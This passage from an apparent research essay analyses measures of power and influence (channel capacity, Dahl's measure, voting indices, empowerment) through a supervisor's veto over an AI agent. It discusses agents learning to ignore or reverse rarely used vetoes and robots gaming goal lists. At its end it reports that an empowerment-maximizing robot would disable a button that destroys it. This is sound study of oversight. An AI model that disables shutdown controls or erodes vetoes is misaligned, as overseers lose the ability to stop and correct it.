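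Suppose A's veto button works only in a control room and B is obedient. An A rewarded for potential influence would enter the room and stay, earning one bit per round without having to press the button. If pressing it reduced A's reward even slightly, A would never press it. An A rewarded for realized influence would also enter, but would then press the button in half of all rounds. The hostile game character that moved from one floor trigger to the next behaved somewhat like the first A, but it planned its moves without learning, and its objective included other capacities.

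The analogy is incomplete because a mountain's height is fixed, whereas B may go on learning. If A never vetoes, B earns no task reward for responding to vetoes, so B may gradually stop obeying them, which would reduce A's potential influence. The bonus that van der Heiden and colleagues give the listener could prevent this, because B would practise responding to actions that A takes only under the hypothetical policy.

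But those practice rounds earn no task reward, so if A never sends a signal outside them, B is rewarded only for responding to it distinctively. A B that halts when told to proceed and proceeds when told to halt gives A the same full bit as an obedient one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues similarly argue that an assistant rewarded for revealing a person's goals can't distinguish a working interface from one wired to produce the wrong outcomes. The task reward would correct a reversed response to a signal in ordinary use. But if the veto is reserved for emergencies, people might not find out what B has learned to do until A first uses it in one.

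Experiments have not yet settled how these pressures combine. Ji and colleagues tested one agent at a time in small grids and know of no method that maximizes potential empowerment at scale in complex continuous environments. A useful next experiment would be to reward A for its transfer empowerment while B keeps learning, record how often A uses its influence, and then force A to send the signals it has stopped sending.

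## Power that is held but not used

An agent that never presses its veto button has no realized influence over B, but if B is obedient, the agent's potential influence is one bit. Political theorists have long argued over whether potential or realized influence makes someone powerful, usually with governments, companies and voters in mind.

### Power as an ability

In 1975 the philosopher Anthony Kenny described the errors of confusing a power with its exercise and confusing it with its vehicle, meaning whatever the power works through. Hume made the first error when he called the distinction between a power and its exercise wholly frivolous. Peter Morriss, who argues in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* that power is best thought of as a form of ability, calls the two errors the *exercise fallacy* and the *vehicle fallacy*. Lukes (2005), in *Power: A Radical View*, accuses a generation of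 political scientists of the exercise fallacy because they equated being powerful with winning. His example of the vehicle fallacy is the belief that military superiority made the United States powerful in Vietnam.

Lukes was also correcting a mistake in the first edition of the book, published in 1974, which had defined power by what A does to B. In the second edition, he says that power is a capacity that its holder may never exercise or need to exercise.

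Transfer entropy is zero for any A that never acts, so someone who used it to measure power would commit the exercise fallacy. Someone who counted A's buttons instead would commit the vehicle fallacy, since 99 of them may have no effect. Channel capacity avoids both fallacies because it depends on what A's actions would do to B.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also treats power as an ability but doesn't reduce it to one number. An agent has at least as much power in one position as in another if the first lets it bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that the second does. If B obeys a supervisor 90% of the time, the supervisor can set the chance of a halt anywhere from 0 to 0.9 by vetoing more or less often. If B always obeys, the range extends to 1, so the supervisor has more power.

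Many positions can't be ranked by whether one range contains the other. If one supervisor can set the chance that B halts between 0.1 and 0.8, and another between 0.3 and 1, neither range contains the other. Capacity ranks the second supervisor higher, at 0.504 bits against 0.398, because the extremes of the second range are easier to distinguish. But someone who needed B to keep running would prefer the first position, which can lower the chance of a halt to 0.1.

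### Why unused power matters

Morriss gives three reasons why people need a concept of power, and Hayward and Lukes (2012) take these up in *Nobody to Shoot?*. The first is practical. Brian Barry remarked that the powerful people in any society must include those the CIA would want to bribe. A bribe changes what an official wants, so the agency needs to know what the official could do with different motives, and the official's current behavior is a poor guide to that.

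People also use the concept to assign responsibility. Suppose B does serious damage and A, who has a veto button, doesn't press it. A has an excuse if the button was disconnected, but otherwise has to explain not using it. The transfer entropy is zero in both cases, but the capacity is one bit only if the button worked. Lukes similarly counts city officials as powerful when they fail to fix a housing shortage that they could have fixed.

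Hayward objects that many such constraints come from the uncoordinated choices of landlords, buyers and lenders, none of whom could have changed the result alone. Together they determine rents, but each might have almost no capacity to change them. Someone looking for powerful individuals would then find none, even though the constraint is real and a society could remove it.

Morriss's third purpose is to judge a society by how far its members are free from one another's power. The philosopher Philip Pettit made this the centre of a theory of freedom in *Republicanism* (1997). Pettit argues that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still dominated, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave lives as they wish only with the master's permission. On this view, freedom requires more than the absence of interference. Oberman's worst-case definition of a person's power,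 described earlier, draws on this idea. In *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (2026), Basteck and Lojkine use the same example to show that someone can be well off without having any power.

Capacity is the same for a kind master and a cruel one with the same means, because it does not depend on what the master currently chooses to do. This matches Pettit's view of the kind master. But Pettit counts a power to interfere as domination only if it is arbitrary, roughly meaning that the people subject to it have no effective check on it. Suppose B has asked A to hold a veto and can cancel the arrangement at will. A's capacity is still one bit under B's present policy, but it is zero if B's policy is chosen to resist A. The second figure is closer to what Pettit cares about.

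### The case for studying exercised power

Robert Dahl gave the best-known definition of power in 1957. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, proposed that A's power over B depends on how far A can make B act differently from how B would have acted anyway. Dahl measured this as a difference between two probabilities:

$$M = p(\text{B responds} \mid \text{A acts}) - p(\text{B responds} \mid \text{A does not act}).$$

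In one of Dahl's examples, a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a polite request from the professor makes no difference. A threat to fail the student raises the chance to 99%, so the professor's power by means of that threat is 0.98.

This formula avoids the exercise fallacy. In the veto example, $M$ is 1 with full obedience and 0.9 with 90% obedience, however rarely A vetoes. $M$ compares the two rows of the channel table, and it is zero exactly when the capacity is zero. It differs from capacity mainly in having a sign. Dahl imagines a son who would otherwise have stayed at home, but who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn. The father's power is −1 by Dahl's measure, while his capacity is one bit.

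Lukes points out that Dahl soon restates the idea as a *successful attempt* by A, and that the research followed this second version. For *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl studied decisions in New Haven about urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations, and counted who got proposals adopted and who blocked other people's. Different people prevailed on different issues, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city.

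Dahl was responding to writers who had claimed that elites ran American society. The sociologist C. Wright Mills had written that whether elites make the big decisions matters less than their being in a position to make them. Dahl replied that Mills had not examined any specific decisions. In Dahl's view, the only strict test was to find cases in which the supposed elite disagreed with everyone else and see whether it regularly got its way. Dahl's colleague Nelson Polsby argued that open conflict is the nearest thing to an experiment on who can affect outcomes. If power need not show up in any decision, it is hard to see what evidence could count against a claim that someone has it.

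The worry is justified if the only evidence is a record of behaviour. As shown earlier, a log without vetoes is consistent with any capacity from 0 to 1 bit. But an inspector can also test the veto once, trace the wiring or run a copy of B, and a lawyer can read the constitution. Lukes accepts that past exercise is evidence of power and that resources are a clue to it, but denies that either is the power itself.

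Exercised power is also harder to observe than the argument assumes. To know that A got B to do something, we have to know what B would have done otherwise, which no record of decisions shows. Dahl ran into this problem in a study with James March and David Nasatir that ranked 34 US senators by their influence on votes between 1946 and 1954. The researchers had no systematic record of what each senator had done before a vote, so they used the votes. Dahl realized that a "chameleon", who always guessed which side would win and joined it, would rank at the top despite having no influence. If half of all bills passed, the chameleon's vote and the result would share one bit of mutual information, although the chameleon's capacity was zero.

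Studying exercised power therefore still requires evidence about what would have happened, but that evidence is usually easier to get because at least one of the two situations has occurred. Dahl's article ends with a dialogue in which an "operationalist" proposes abandoning a concept that researchers can rarely measure. The theorist replies that the concept is still the standard for judging what is wrong with the measures they do use. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, argues that Dahl's critics mostly attacked one of the six working measures in *Who Governs?* and mistook it for the concept.

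The behavioural case is stronger when the aim is to explain events. The sociologist Bruno Latour complained that appeals to power explain nothing, and Lukes compares this complaint to Molière's mockery of a doctor who says opium puts people to sleep by its "dormitive power". If B halted ten times in 1,000 rounds, A's ten vetoes explain the halts, and A's ability to veto in the other 990 rounds adds nothing to that explanation. This is true as long as B takes no account of what A might do.

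### Anticipated reactions

In 1937 the political scientist Carl Friedrich described what became known as the *rule of anticipated reactions*, which holds that people adjust their behaviour to the reaction they expect from someone else. Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, objected that Dahl's conditions excluded such influence because they required A to do something. According to Baldwin, Dahl changed the definition in 1976 in response to a later book by Nagel, so that power could begin with A's preferences instead of A's acts.

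Suppose B submits a plan every morning, either safe or risky, and A approves or vetoes it. On half the days, a risky plan would be worth 5 to B and a safe plan would be worth 4. On the other days, B does better with a safe plan. A vetoed plan is worth nothing. A has announced that it will veto every risky plan, so B submits only safe ones, and A approves them all.

The transfer entropy from A to B is zero because A's action never varies. The capacity from A's decision to whether the plan goes ahead is one bit, because A could veto a safe plan too, so capacity reflects the unused veto. But the record and the capacity would be the same if B were replaced with an agent that prefers safe plans every day. A's rule kept the first B from taking risks on half of all days, but it would make no difference to the second.

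A doesn't need to be this strict. B will avoid risky plans if A vetoes each one with a probability above 20%, since $5 \times 0.8 = 4$. If A's rule is to veto 25% of risky plans, B never submits one and A never acts. If A vetoes only 15%, B submits a risky plan on half of all days, and the transfer entropy from A's decisions to the fate of B's plans is about 0.305 bits per day. Realized influence is therefore higher under the 15% rule, even though it fails to deter B.

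#### Making A's policy the input

We can't distinguish the two kinds of B by measuring capacity, because capacity is measured with B's policy held fixed, and in the first case A has already influenced that policy. Once B has submitted a safe plan, changing A's decision doesn't show what B would have submitted to a more lenient supervisor. To find out, we have to change A's rule, let B learn of the change and see what B submits.

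As an illustration, and not an established measure, we can treat A's announced rule $\Theta$ as the input to a channel and B's plan $Y$ as the output:

$$C_{\text{rule}} = \max_{p(\theta)} I(\Theta; Y).$$

Suppose A announces one of two rules: approve every plan, or veto every risky one. Half of B's plans are risky under the first rule, and none are under the second. These probabilities are the same as for a veto that B obeys half the time, so the capacity is 0.322 bits for a single plan. If each rule stays in force for ten days and the output is all ten plans, the capacity is 0.994 bits, close to the limit of one bit for a choice between two rules. If B prefers safe plans anyway, the capacity is zero.

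The skills that Ji and colleagues use as inputs are also complete policies, but here B knows which policy is in force and chooses its own accordingly.

$C_{\text{rule}}$ still measures potential influence, because it gives the most information that A's choice of rule could convey, whichever rule A has chosen. If A never changes its rule, the rule actually conveys no information, for the same reason that a constant action conveys none. To measure how far the present rule has shaped B, we need to compare it with a baseline. Dahl's formula can do this if we replace the act with the rule. The probability of a safe plan is 1 under the strict rule and 0.5 under the lenient one, so the difference is 0.5. The result depends on the baseline, which could be no supervisor, a lenient supervisor or the previous supervisor.

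B's belief about the veto can matter more than the veto itself. If someone disconnects A's veto button and B doesn't find out, B goes on submitting safe plans, which A approves as before.

| | Transfer entropy | Capacity from A's decision to the outcome | Change that A's rule makes to B's plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| B deterred, veto works | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B prefers safe plans, veto works | 0 | 1 | 0 |
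| B deterred, veto secretly disconnected | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The daily record is the same in all three rows. In the last row, A couldn't stop any plan, but could still change what B submits by announcing a new rule. Since B never tests the veto, A could keep this influence long after losing the ability to block plans.

#### Evidence for something that didn't happen

Critics in the power debate called this kind of abstention a "non-event" that nobody could verify. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who had argued that the powerful often prevail by keeping issues from coming up, replied that the decisions that keep issues off the agenda can be observed. That reply doesn't help when B is deterred, since A makes no such decision from day to day. But a researcher can still compare periods or places in which A's rule differs.

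Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes discusses at length, compares Gary and East Chicago, two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar pollution. East Chicago acted against it in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. A single company, U.S. Steel, dominated Gary, and Crenson argued that its reputation for power was enough to keep the issue from coming up, without much action by the company.

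Baldwin objects that Lukes treats the case as domination by assuming that cleaner air would not have reduced employment. If it would have, the people of Gary may have kept quiet because they preferred to keep the jobs. This is again the problem of the two kinds of B, and comparing two cities can't settle it. Stronger evidence would come from a change in what the company was known to want while the number of jobs at stake stayed the same.

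### A priori and actual voting power

Voting theorists face a similar question about what to hold fixed. Suppose three voters have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51 to pass. A voter is *decisive* if changing that voter's choice would change the result. The smallest voter is decisive only when the voter with 50 says yes and the voter with 49 says no. If all combinations of the other two voters' choices are equally likely, this happens a quarter of the time.

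| Votes held | Decisive if the others' votes are equally likely | Decisive if the two large voters always agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 49 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 |

(In the last column, the shared position of the two large voters is equally likely to be yes or no, and the smallest voter decides independently.)

The first column of probabilities is the *Banzhaf measure* of voting power. By this measure, the voter with 49 votes is no more powerful than the voter with one, so judging power by counting votes would be an example of the vehicle fallacy. In the *Shapley–Shubik index*, voters instead join a coalition one at a time, in random order, and credit goes to the pivotal voter, the one who turns it into a winning coalition. Here the largest voter is pivotal in four of the six possible orders and each of the others in one. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion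 of Power*, discusses the Shapley–Shubik definition alongside others from political science.

The Banzhaf figure is also Dahl's $M$. If every combination of the others' votes is equally likely, a motion passes half the time when the smallest voter votes yes and a quarter of the time when that voter votes no, a difference of 0.25. The smallest voter's capacity is one bit when their vote is decisive and zero otherwise, which averages 0.25 bits if they can see the other votes. If they can't, it is only 0.049 bits.

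If the two large voters always agree, all of these figures are zero for the smallest voter. Researchers have long disputed whether that voter has lost power. Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover distinguish *a priori* voting power, which comes from the decision rule alone, from *actual* voting power, which also depends on what the voters want and the pressures they face. They work with a priori power because actual power depends on too many things, especially for anyone designing a fair rule. They also warn that including preferences changes the question from who can get what to who does get what.

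Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler argue that if power is by definition the ability to affect outcomes, it comes from the rules of the game and can't depend on what the players prefer. Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén disagree, and measure power by how an outcome changes when a player's preferences change slightly.

Basteck and Lojkine propose measuring an agent's power by holding everyone else's actual preferences fixed and varying only the agent's own. The outcomes that can result make up the agent's *menu*. If the large voters both favour a motion, the smallest voter's menu is {Yes}. If the voter with 50 is for it and the voter with 49 is against, the menu is {Yes, No}. The menu doesn't depend on what the smallest voter actually prefers, so that voter doesn't count as powerful merely for getting their way.

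Braham and Holler's argument is sound only for the preferences of the agent whose power is being measured. A may be able to halt B without wanting to, but that ability depends on whether B would obey. The capacities in earlier sections are consistent with this, since they hold B's policy fixed and vary A's. When each of A's choices leads to one outcome with certainty, the capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes A can bring about.

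Basteck and Lojkine derive a priori power by averaging the size of a voter's menu over the other voters' possible preferences, treated as equally likely. For the smallest voter, this gives $2 \times \tfrac{1}{4} + 1 \times \tfrac{3}{4} = 1.25$ outcomes, compared with 1 for a powerless voter. This average is useful to someone writing a constitution for voters whose opinions nobody knows yet. It would mislead someone deciding whether to lobby the smallest voter this year, although that voter could become decisive if the large voters disagreed.

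Morriss draws a related distinction between *ability*, which is general, and *ableness*, which is what someone can do in their actual circumstances. Barry held that a pivotal voter has ableness but not ability. Dowding (1990), in *Ableness and ability*, argues that such a voter has neither, and that the distinction matters more for moral questions about power and liberty than for logical ones.

The menu approach doesn't yet cover deterrence. Basteck and Lojkine study only mechanisms in which reporting one's true preferences is a best choice whatever the others do, so nobody needs to anticipate anyone else's reaction. They hope to extend the approach to cases in which other players adapt when one player changes.

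A method proposed by Joseph-Simon Görlach and Nicolas Motz in 2024 allows for this. *Mapping Power Relations* (De Luca 2025) describes it as replacing one player's preferences with different ones and measuring how much the outcomes of the game change. In voting games, it reproduces the classical indices. In the daily plans example, if A acquired B's preferences, A would approve everything, and B, knowing this, would submit risky plans on half of all days. The method holds B's preferences fixed but lets B's plans change, so it detects the effect of a veto that A never uses.

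The result depends on which preferences the researcher substitutes. De Luca objects that the method leaves this choice to the researcher, while Basteck and Lojkine describe the substitutes as the other players' preferences. In that case, a master who wanted exactly what the slave wanted would seem to have no power, because swapping their preferences would change nothing.

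## Where channel capacity misstates power

Channel capacity reflects a veto that A never uses, while transfer entropy does not. But channel capacity counts distinguishable outcomes regardless of whether anyone cares about them or how hard it would be for A to bring them about.

### Options that nobody wants

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person, A, who stands in a hub connected to four rooms and wants to enter one of them. The hub also has a board of seven on-off switches that affect nothing else. A robot, B, follows one of two policies. It either lets A flip the switches but keeps the doors shut, or opens the doors on request but freezes the switches. Anyone who enters a room stays there, and the interaction lasts three steps.

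With the switches working, the person can flip any one switch or wait, which gives them eight distinguishable options at each step. Nothing is random, so the capacity over three steps is $3\log_2 8 = 9$ bits. With the doors working, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or never enter one. That makes 13 possible histories and a capacity of $\log_2 13$, about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximized the person's capacity would therefore shut the doors, and the person could reach none of their goals.

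For $N$ rooms, $m$ switches and $T$ steps, the switches have a capacity of $T\log_2(m+1)$ and the doors have a capacity of $\log_2(NT+1)$. The switches' capacity is higher whenever there are more switches than rooms, and the difference can grow without limit. It is also higher when only the final state is counted. After three steps, the board can be in 64 arrangements, or 6 bits, while the doors allow five final positions, or 2.32 bits.

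The best reply is that the analyst chose the wrong output. In the model of Shah and colleagues, a sensor selects the parts of the state that an agent wants to control. If the sensor here records only the person's room, the capacity is zero with the switches and still 3.70 bits with the doors. That solves the problem, but someone has to decide what to leave out, and capacity was appealing partly because it needed no list of what people want. The decision matters most where A controls many details that are irrelevant to its goals. In the random environments discussed earlier, every outcome was a possible goal, and capacity was a fairly good guide.

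Capacity also ignores whether A's actions have the effects A expects. Suppose a person can ask an interface for either of two outcomes. The request succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that doesn't depend on what the person wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then swap the two outcomes, so the person never gets what they ask for. The capacity is 0.9 bits both before and after the swap. So is goal revelation, the information that the results carry about the person's goal, because an observer who knows about the swap can infer the goal equally well.

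If A discovers that the effects of its two requests have been swapped, it can ask for the opposite of what it wants and have as much control as before. Channel capacity therefore correctly measures what a well-informed A could do, but it overstates the power of an A who has no chance to learn of the swap, such as a supervisor whose emergency veto is wired backwards.

One can detect the swap from a log if it records what the person wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare how often people attain the goal they are pursuing with how often the same results would satisfy a goal picked at random. With the working interface, the two rates are 90% and 45%. With the scrambled one, they are zero and 45%, so pursuing a goal makes the person less likely to attain it. The paper also uses these rates to calculate a lower bound on goal revelation. This bound is higher for the scrambled interface (0.86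 bits) than for the working one (0.65 bits), so someone who compared only the bits would choose the wrong interface.

### Adapting to new goals

One defence of counting useless options is that they might become useful later, when A's goals change. Ji and colleagues give this some support. As described earlier, they show that in a world with finitely many states, more information guarantees a higher minimum reward on a task the agent learns about only afterwards. But a higher minimum doesn't imply a higher reward, and they also show that capacity can rank two positions in the wrong order.

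Their example compares two reliable destinations with three less reliable ones. Suppose one dispatcher can send B to either of two depots without fail. Another can name any of three depots, and B goes to the named one 85% of the time and to each of the others 7.5% of the time. The capacities are 1 bit and 0.825 bits. Suppose also that each depot's value is drawn independently from the same normal distribution with a mean of zero, and that each dispatcher learns the values before giving an order. The expected value of the depot B reaches is 0.56 standard deviations for the first dispatcher and 0.66 for the second. The second dispatcher does better despite the lower capacity, because the extra choice is worth more than the lost reliability.

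In continuous worlds, channel capacity and power can disagree by any amount. Suppose A can place B at any of 1,024 points within a single millimetre, and a precise sensor can tell them apart. By this measure, A has 10 bits of influence, and finer control would add more. But if the value of a location changes smoothly, all the points are worth nearly the same. Ji and colleagues prove that capacity can grow without limit in such cases while the benefit of choosing shrinks towards zero. They prove something similar for discrete worlds in which rewards vary mainly in ways that the agent can't control.

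In the experiments, the guaranteed minimum was closest to the actual reward when the agent had firm control over a few distinct outcomes, and became less informative as the number of skills grew. Capacity is therefore a more reliable measure of power for an agent with a veto than for one with many similar actions to choose from.

### Stakes

A switch that shuts B down gives A 1 bit of influence, while a menu of 1,024 wallpapers for B's screen gives A 10 bits. With both, A has 11 bits and would lose 10 by giving up the wallpapers but only 1 by giving up the switch.

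Someone defending capacity could answer that these two figures aren't comparable because they measure different outputs. If the output is whether B is running, the switch scores 1 bit and the wallpapers score zero. The veto example avoids the problem by using a single output, which works well when one outcome clearly matters most. This doesn't help compare a supervisor who can halt B with one who can redirect B's spending, because those two have no common output to measure.

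Replacing bits with another unit doesn't solve the problem. Oberman measures an oracle's power by the largest shift it can cause in the probabilities of what happens. This measure gives changing the wallpaper the same score as shutting B down, whereas channel capacity gives the wallpaper a higher score.

To rank the switch higher, we have to say how much the outcomes matter. The adaptation objective of Ji and colleagues can include this if the spread of value varies between outcomes. Suppose the values of B running and B halted each have a standard deviation of 1,000, and the value of each wallpaper has a standard deviation of 1. If A learns the values before choosing, A can expect to gain about 564 from the switch and about 3.2 from the wallpapers. Most people would want this ranking, but it follows from the standard deviations we chose.

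### What it costs A to act

Vetoing often enough to use the full capacity could ruin the work that A supervises. Information theorists allow for this by giving each action a cost $b(a)$ and limiting the average cost to some amount $\beta$:

$$C(\beta) = \max_{p(a)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[b(A)] \,\le\, \beta} I(A;Y).$$

Agrell (2012), in *Conditions for a Monotonic Channel Capacity*, calls this the *capacity–cost function*. If a veto costs 1 and silence costs nothing, $\beta$ is the largest share of rounds in which A may veto. When B is fully obedient, the mutual information is the entropy of A's action, so for $\beta$ up to one half,

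$$C(\beta) = -\beta\log_2\beta - (1-\beta)\log_2(1-\beta).$$

| Largest permitted veto rate | Full obedience | 90% obedience |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.069 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 0.390 |
| 50% or more | 1 | 0.763 |

The figures for 1% are the original supervisor's realized influence, and those in the last row are the full capacities. Raising the cost limit therefore traces a single curve from realized to potential influence. The first 1% of vetoes adds 0.081 bits, while an increase from 49% to 50% adds only 0.0003. *A Generalized Typicality for Abstract Alphabets* (2014) proves that capacity–cost functions are always concave, which means that each further unit of cost adds no more capacity than the one before.

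Agrell proves that capacity never falls as the budget rises if the channel doesn't change with use. A supervisor can easily violate this condition. Suppose B's obedience falls by one percentage point for each percentage point A adds to its veto rate. The information A conveys then peaks at about 0.49 bits, when A vetoes in 23% of rounds, and drops to 0.31 bits at a veto rate of 50%. Agrell discusses similar peaks in models of optical fibre where stronger signals create more noise, and warns that reliable communication may not be possible at the maximum rate calculated from such a model.

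#### Where the limit comes from

A contract that allows A ten vetoes in every thousand rounds limits what A can do, so the calculation should include that limit. If A could veto more often but prefers not to, setting $\beta$ to 1% would measure A's habits and repeat the exercise fallacy. In many cases between these two, A could veto more often, but only by losing money or allies.

In *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining* (1962), the economist John Harsanyi argued that any measure of power should include costs as well as the changes A can cause in B's behaviour. He called what it costs A to acquire or use the power the *costs* of A's power, and what it costs B to refuse the *strength* of A's power.

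Baldwin's *Inter-nation influence revisited* applies both ideas to international politics. Few people would have thought American policy in Vietnam appropriate if success had meant anarchy at home. North Vietnam might have been unable to make the Americans withdraw, but it could increase the losses they would suffer by staying. Baldwin suggests that scholars would be slower to dismiss economic sanctions if they considered strength as well as changes in behaviour.

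The capacity–cost function includes the first of Harsanyi's costs, the cost to A of influencing B. It does not separately represent the second, the cost to B of refusing, although that cost is often part of why B obeys. If a sanction hurts B without changing what B does, the capacity from A to B's actions is zero. The capacity reflects the sanction only if the channel's output includes whatever B loses, such as wealth.

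B can also weaken A without disobeying, by raising A's costs. Nagel criticized Harsanyi's treatment of the costs of power and stressed how the weaker party influences the stronger. Suppose A's budget covers vetoes in 10% of rounds, and B obeys every veto but takes twice as long as before to restart. If this doubles the cost of a veto, the same budget covers vetoes in only 5% of rounds, and A's capacity falls from 0.469 to 0.286 bits.

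#### Other ways to include costs

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose reporting *empowerment per joule*. Such ratios need care. If A supervises an obedient B and only vetoes are counted as using energy, A conveys 2 bits per veto at a veto rate of 50%, 8.1 at 1% and 11.4 at 0.1%, and the ratio keeps growing as A does less. Takahashi and Hayashi ask researchers to say whether they count total energy or only the extra energy that acting requires, to avoid implying that control takes no energy. If keeping A on duty for a round uses a tenth as much energy as a veto, and that energy is counted too, the ratio peaks at 2.4 bits per veto's worth of energy, when A vetoes in about 16% of rounds.

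A budget can also be a hard limit. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines *feasible empowerment* as the capacity when A may choose only action sequences that stay within its initial budget. If A may veto at most once in ten rounds, it has 11 possible sequences, which can carry 3.46 bits to an obedient B. If A could instead veto in 10% of rounds on average, the capacity would be 4.69 bits per ten rounds, because A could veto several times in one stretch of ten rounds and not at all in others. With 100 vetoes in 1,000 rounds, the two limits give nearly the same capacity, 465 and 469 bits.

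### One decisive act

Capacity is a long-run measure. Agrell explains that it is the highest rate at which a sender can communicate with as few errors as desired, provided that the coded messages are long enough. If B obeys 90% of vetoes, A's capacity is 0.763 bits per round, so A could send about 763 bits in 1,000 rounds with hardly any errors by spreading each message over many rounds. A supervisor who needs B to halt immediately can't spread the command out this way.

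A can have the same channel capacity over two agents that respond very differently in an emergency. Suppose the first agent obeys half of A's vetoes and never halts otherwise, while the second misreads A's signal 18% of the time, whether or not it is a veto. A's capacity over each is about 0.32 bits, but a single veto stops the first agent half the time and the second 82% of the time.

Acts that A can't repeat also score low. Over 1,000 rounds, a supervisor who can pause and restart an obedient B has a capacity of 1,000 bits. If the supervisor can only shut B down permanently, they can choose only whether and when to do it. That gives 1,001 possible outcomes, or about 10 bits, even though permanent shutdown is the more drastic power. The same effect lowered the score of the working doors, since entering a room ended the person's choices.

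Channel capacity is easier to defend as a measure of power when each of A's actions has a certain result, because A can then bring about any outcome that capacity counts on the first attempt, without coding. When results are uncertain, we can instead ask how many messages A could convey in a single round with a given risk of error. If B obeys 90% of vetoes, A can convey one bit per round if we allow a 10% risk of error, but nothing if we allow only 5%.

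Repeating a veto is a simple form of coding. If B ignores each veto independently with probability 10%, three vetoes in a row will halt it 99.9% of the time. Suppose instead that one agent in ten ignores every veto and the rest always obey. A supervisor who doesn't know which kind it has faces the same probabilities for a single veto, but repeating the veto no longer raises the chance of a halt above 90%. In an emergency, the useful figure is the probability that a veto works within the time available, and Dahl's measure of power is closer to this than capacity is.

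### Counting the goals that A can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power by the goals they could attain. A goal $g$ is a set of states that the person might like the world to be in. The person's *capability* $C_g(s)$ is the probability that they would reach the goal from state $s$ if they pursued it, with a discount $\gamma$ for each step of delay. It is 1 if the goal already holds, zero if the interaction has ended without it, and otherwise

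$$C_g(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_g(s')\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The person's power combines the capabilities for all possible goals:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

Someone who can reach any of $k$ goals with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), describes the measure as the effective number of goals a person can reach.

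Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for $I(s)$ from a list of conditions. For example, adding an unreachable goal must not change $I(s)$, and a choice between two certain outcomes must give a higher $I(s)$ than a choice between two coin tosses. The second condition requires the exponent $\zeta$ to be greater than 1, and they recommend 2.

We can apply this to the veto by treating "B halted" and "B running" as the goals for a single round and ignoring the discount. If B obeys 90% of vetoes, the capabilities are 0.9 and 1, and A's power is $\log_2(0.81 + 1)$, or 0.856 bits, compared with a capacity of 0.763 bits. For the two dispatchers, the measure gives 1 bit with two reliable depots and 1.12 bits with three less reliable ones, which ranks them in the same order as their expected rewards. The order reverses when $\zeta$ is above about 2.5, so choosing the exponent is partly a judgement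 about how much reliability matters.

#### The choice of goals

The measure gives the right answer for the switchboard if there are five possible goals, one for being in each of the four rooms and one for being in the hub. The person then has zero bits of power with the switches and 2.32 bits with the doors. The measure also gives the right answer for the scrambled interface, because the person would never reach either goal by asking for it.

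Both results depend on the list of goals. If every complete state of the switchboard world counts as a separate goal, the switches give the person 6 bits and the doors give 2.32, the same as when capacity counted final states. Heitzig and Potham require only that every state belong to at least one goal, and their measure treats all goals alike. If each wallpaper is a goal, the wallpapers still count for 10 bits and the shutdown switch for 1 bit.

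They suggest taking the list of goals from what large language models have learned about people in general, instead of finding out what each particular person wants. They also warn that a poor choice of goals could lead a system to wishful thinking. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot that maximizes this measure can game the choice of goals.

#### A model of the person

The measure also needs a model of how the person would behave in pursuit of each goal. This allows for human error, which capacity ignores. Suppose a person faces $k$ options with different results and picks the one they want with probability $e^{\beta_h}/(e^{\beta_h}+k-1)$, where a higher $\beta_h$ means fewer mistakes. Heitzig and Potham show that power is greatest when the number of options is about

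$$k = \frac{e^{\beta_h}-1}{\zeta-1}.$$

With $\beta_h = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, the person's power is highest at 19 options. Going from 19 to 100 options raises the capacity from 4.25 to 6.64 bits but reduces the person's power from 2.40 to 1.51 bits, because they then find the option they want only 17% of the time. If the model underestimates how reliably the person chooses what they want, it will also underestimate their power.

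The main measures differ in what they assume about goals:

| Measure | Goals or rewards | How likely or important each is | How A would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | None, but the analyst chooses the output | Not needed | In whatever way conveys most information |
| Adaptation (Ji and colleagues) | Rewards for every state | A probability distribution over rewards | Picks the best available skill |
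| Goal revelation (Ruiz-Serra and colleagues) | A list of possible goals | A probability for each, usually equal | A model for each goal |
| Capability (Heitzig and Potham) | A list that covers every state | All goals count equally | A model for each goal |

None of these requires knowledge of A's actual goal, so all of them can describe what A could do with different motives.

To measure A's influence over B with the capability measure, one would choose goals that concern B's states, as in the veto calculation above. Heitzig and Potham leave for later work the question of how one person's abilities affect another's power, but their analysis of a robot that tries to raise a person's power suggests that the choice of weights will matter there too. In most of the cases they consider, the robot would let the person pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because its destruction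 would permanently end its help with other goals. Yet that button may be the most important option to count when measuring how much control people have over the robot. Heitzig and Potham also mention weighting goals by how likely the person is to hold them, but people rarely want to use a last resort, so those weights could make the button count for even less.
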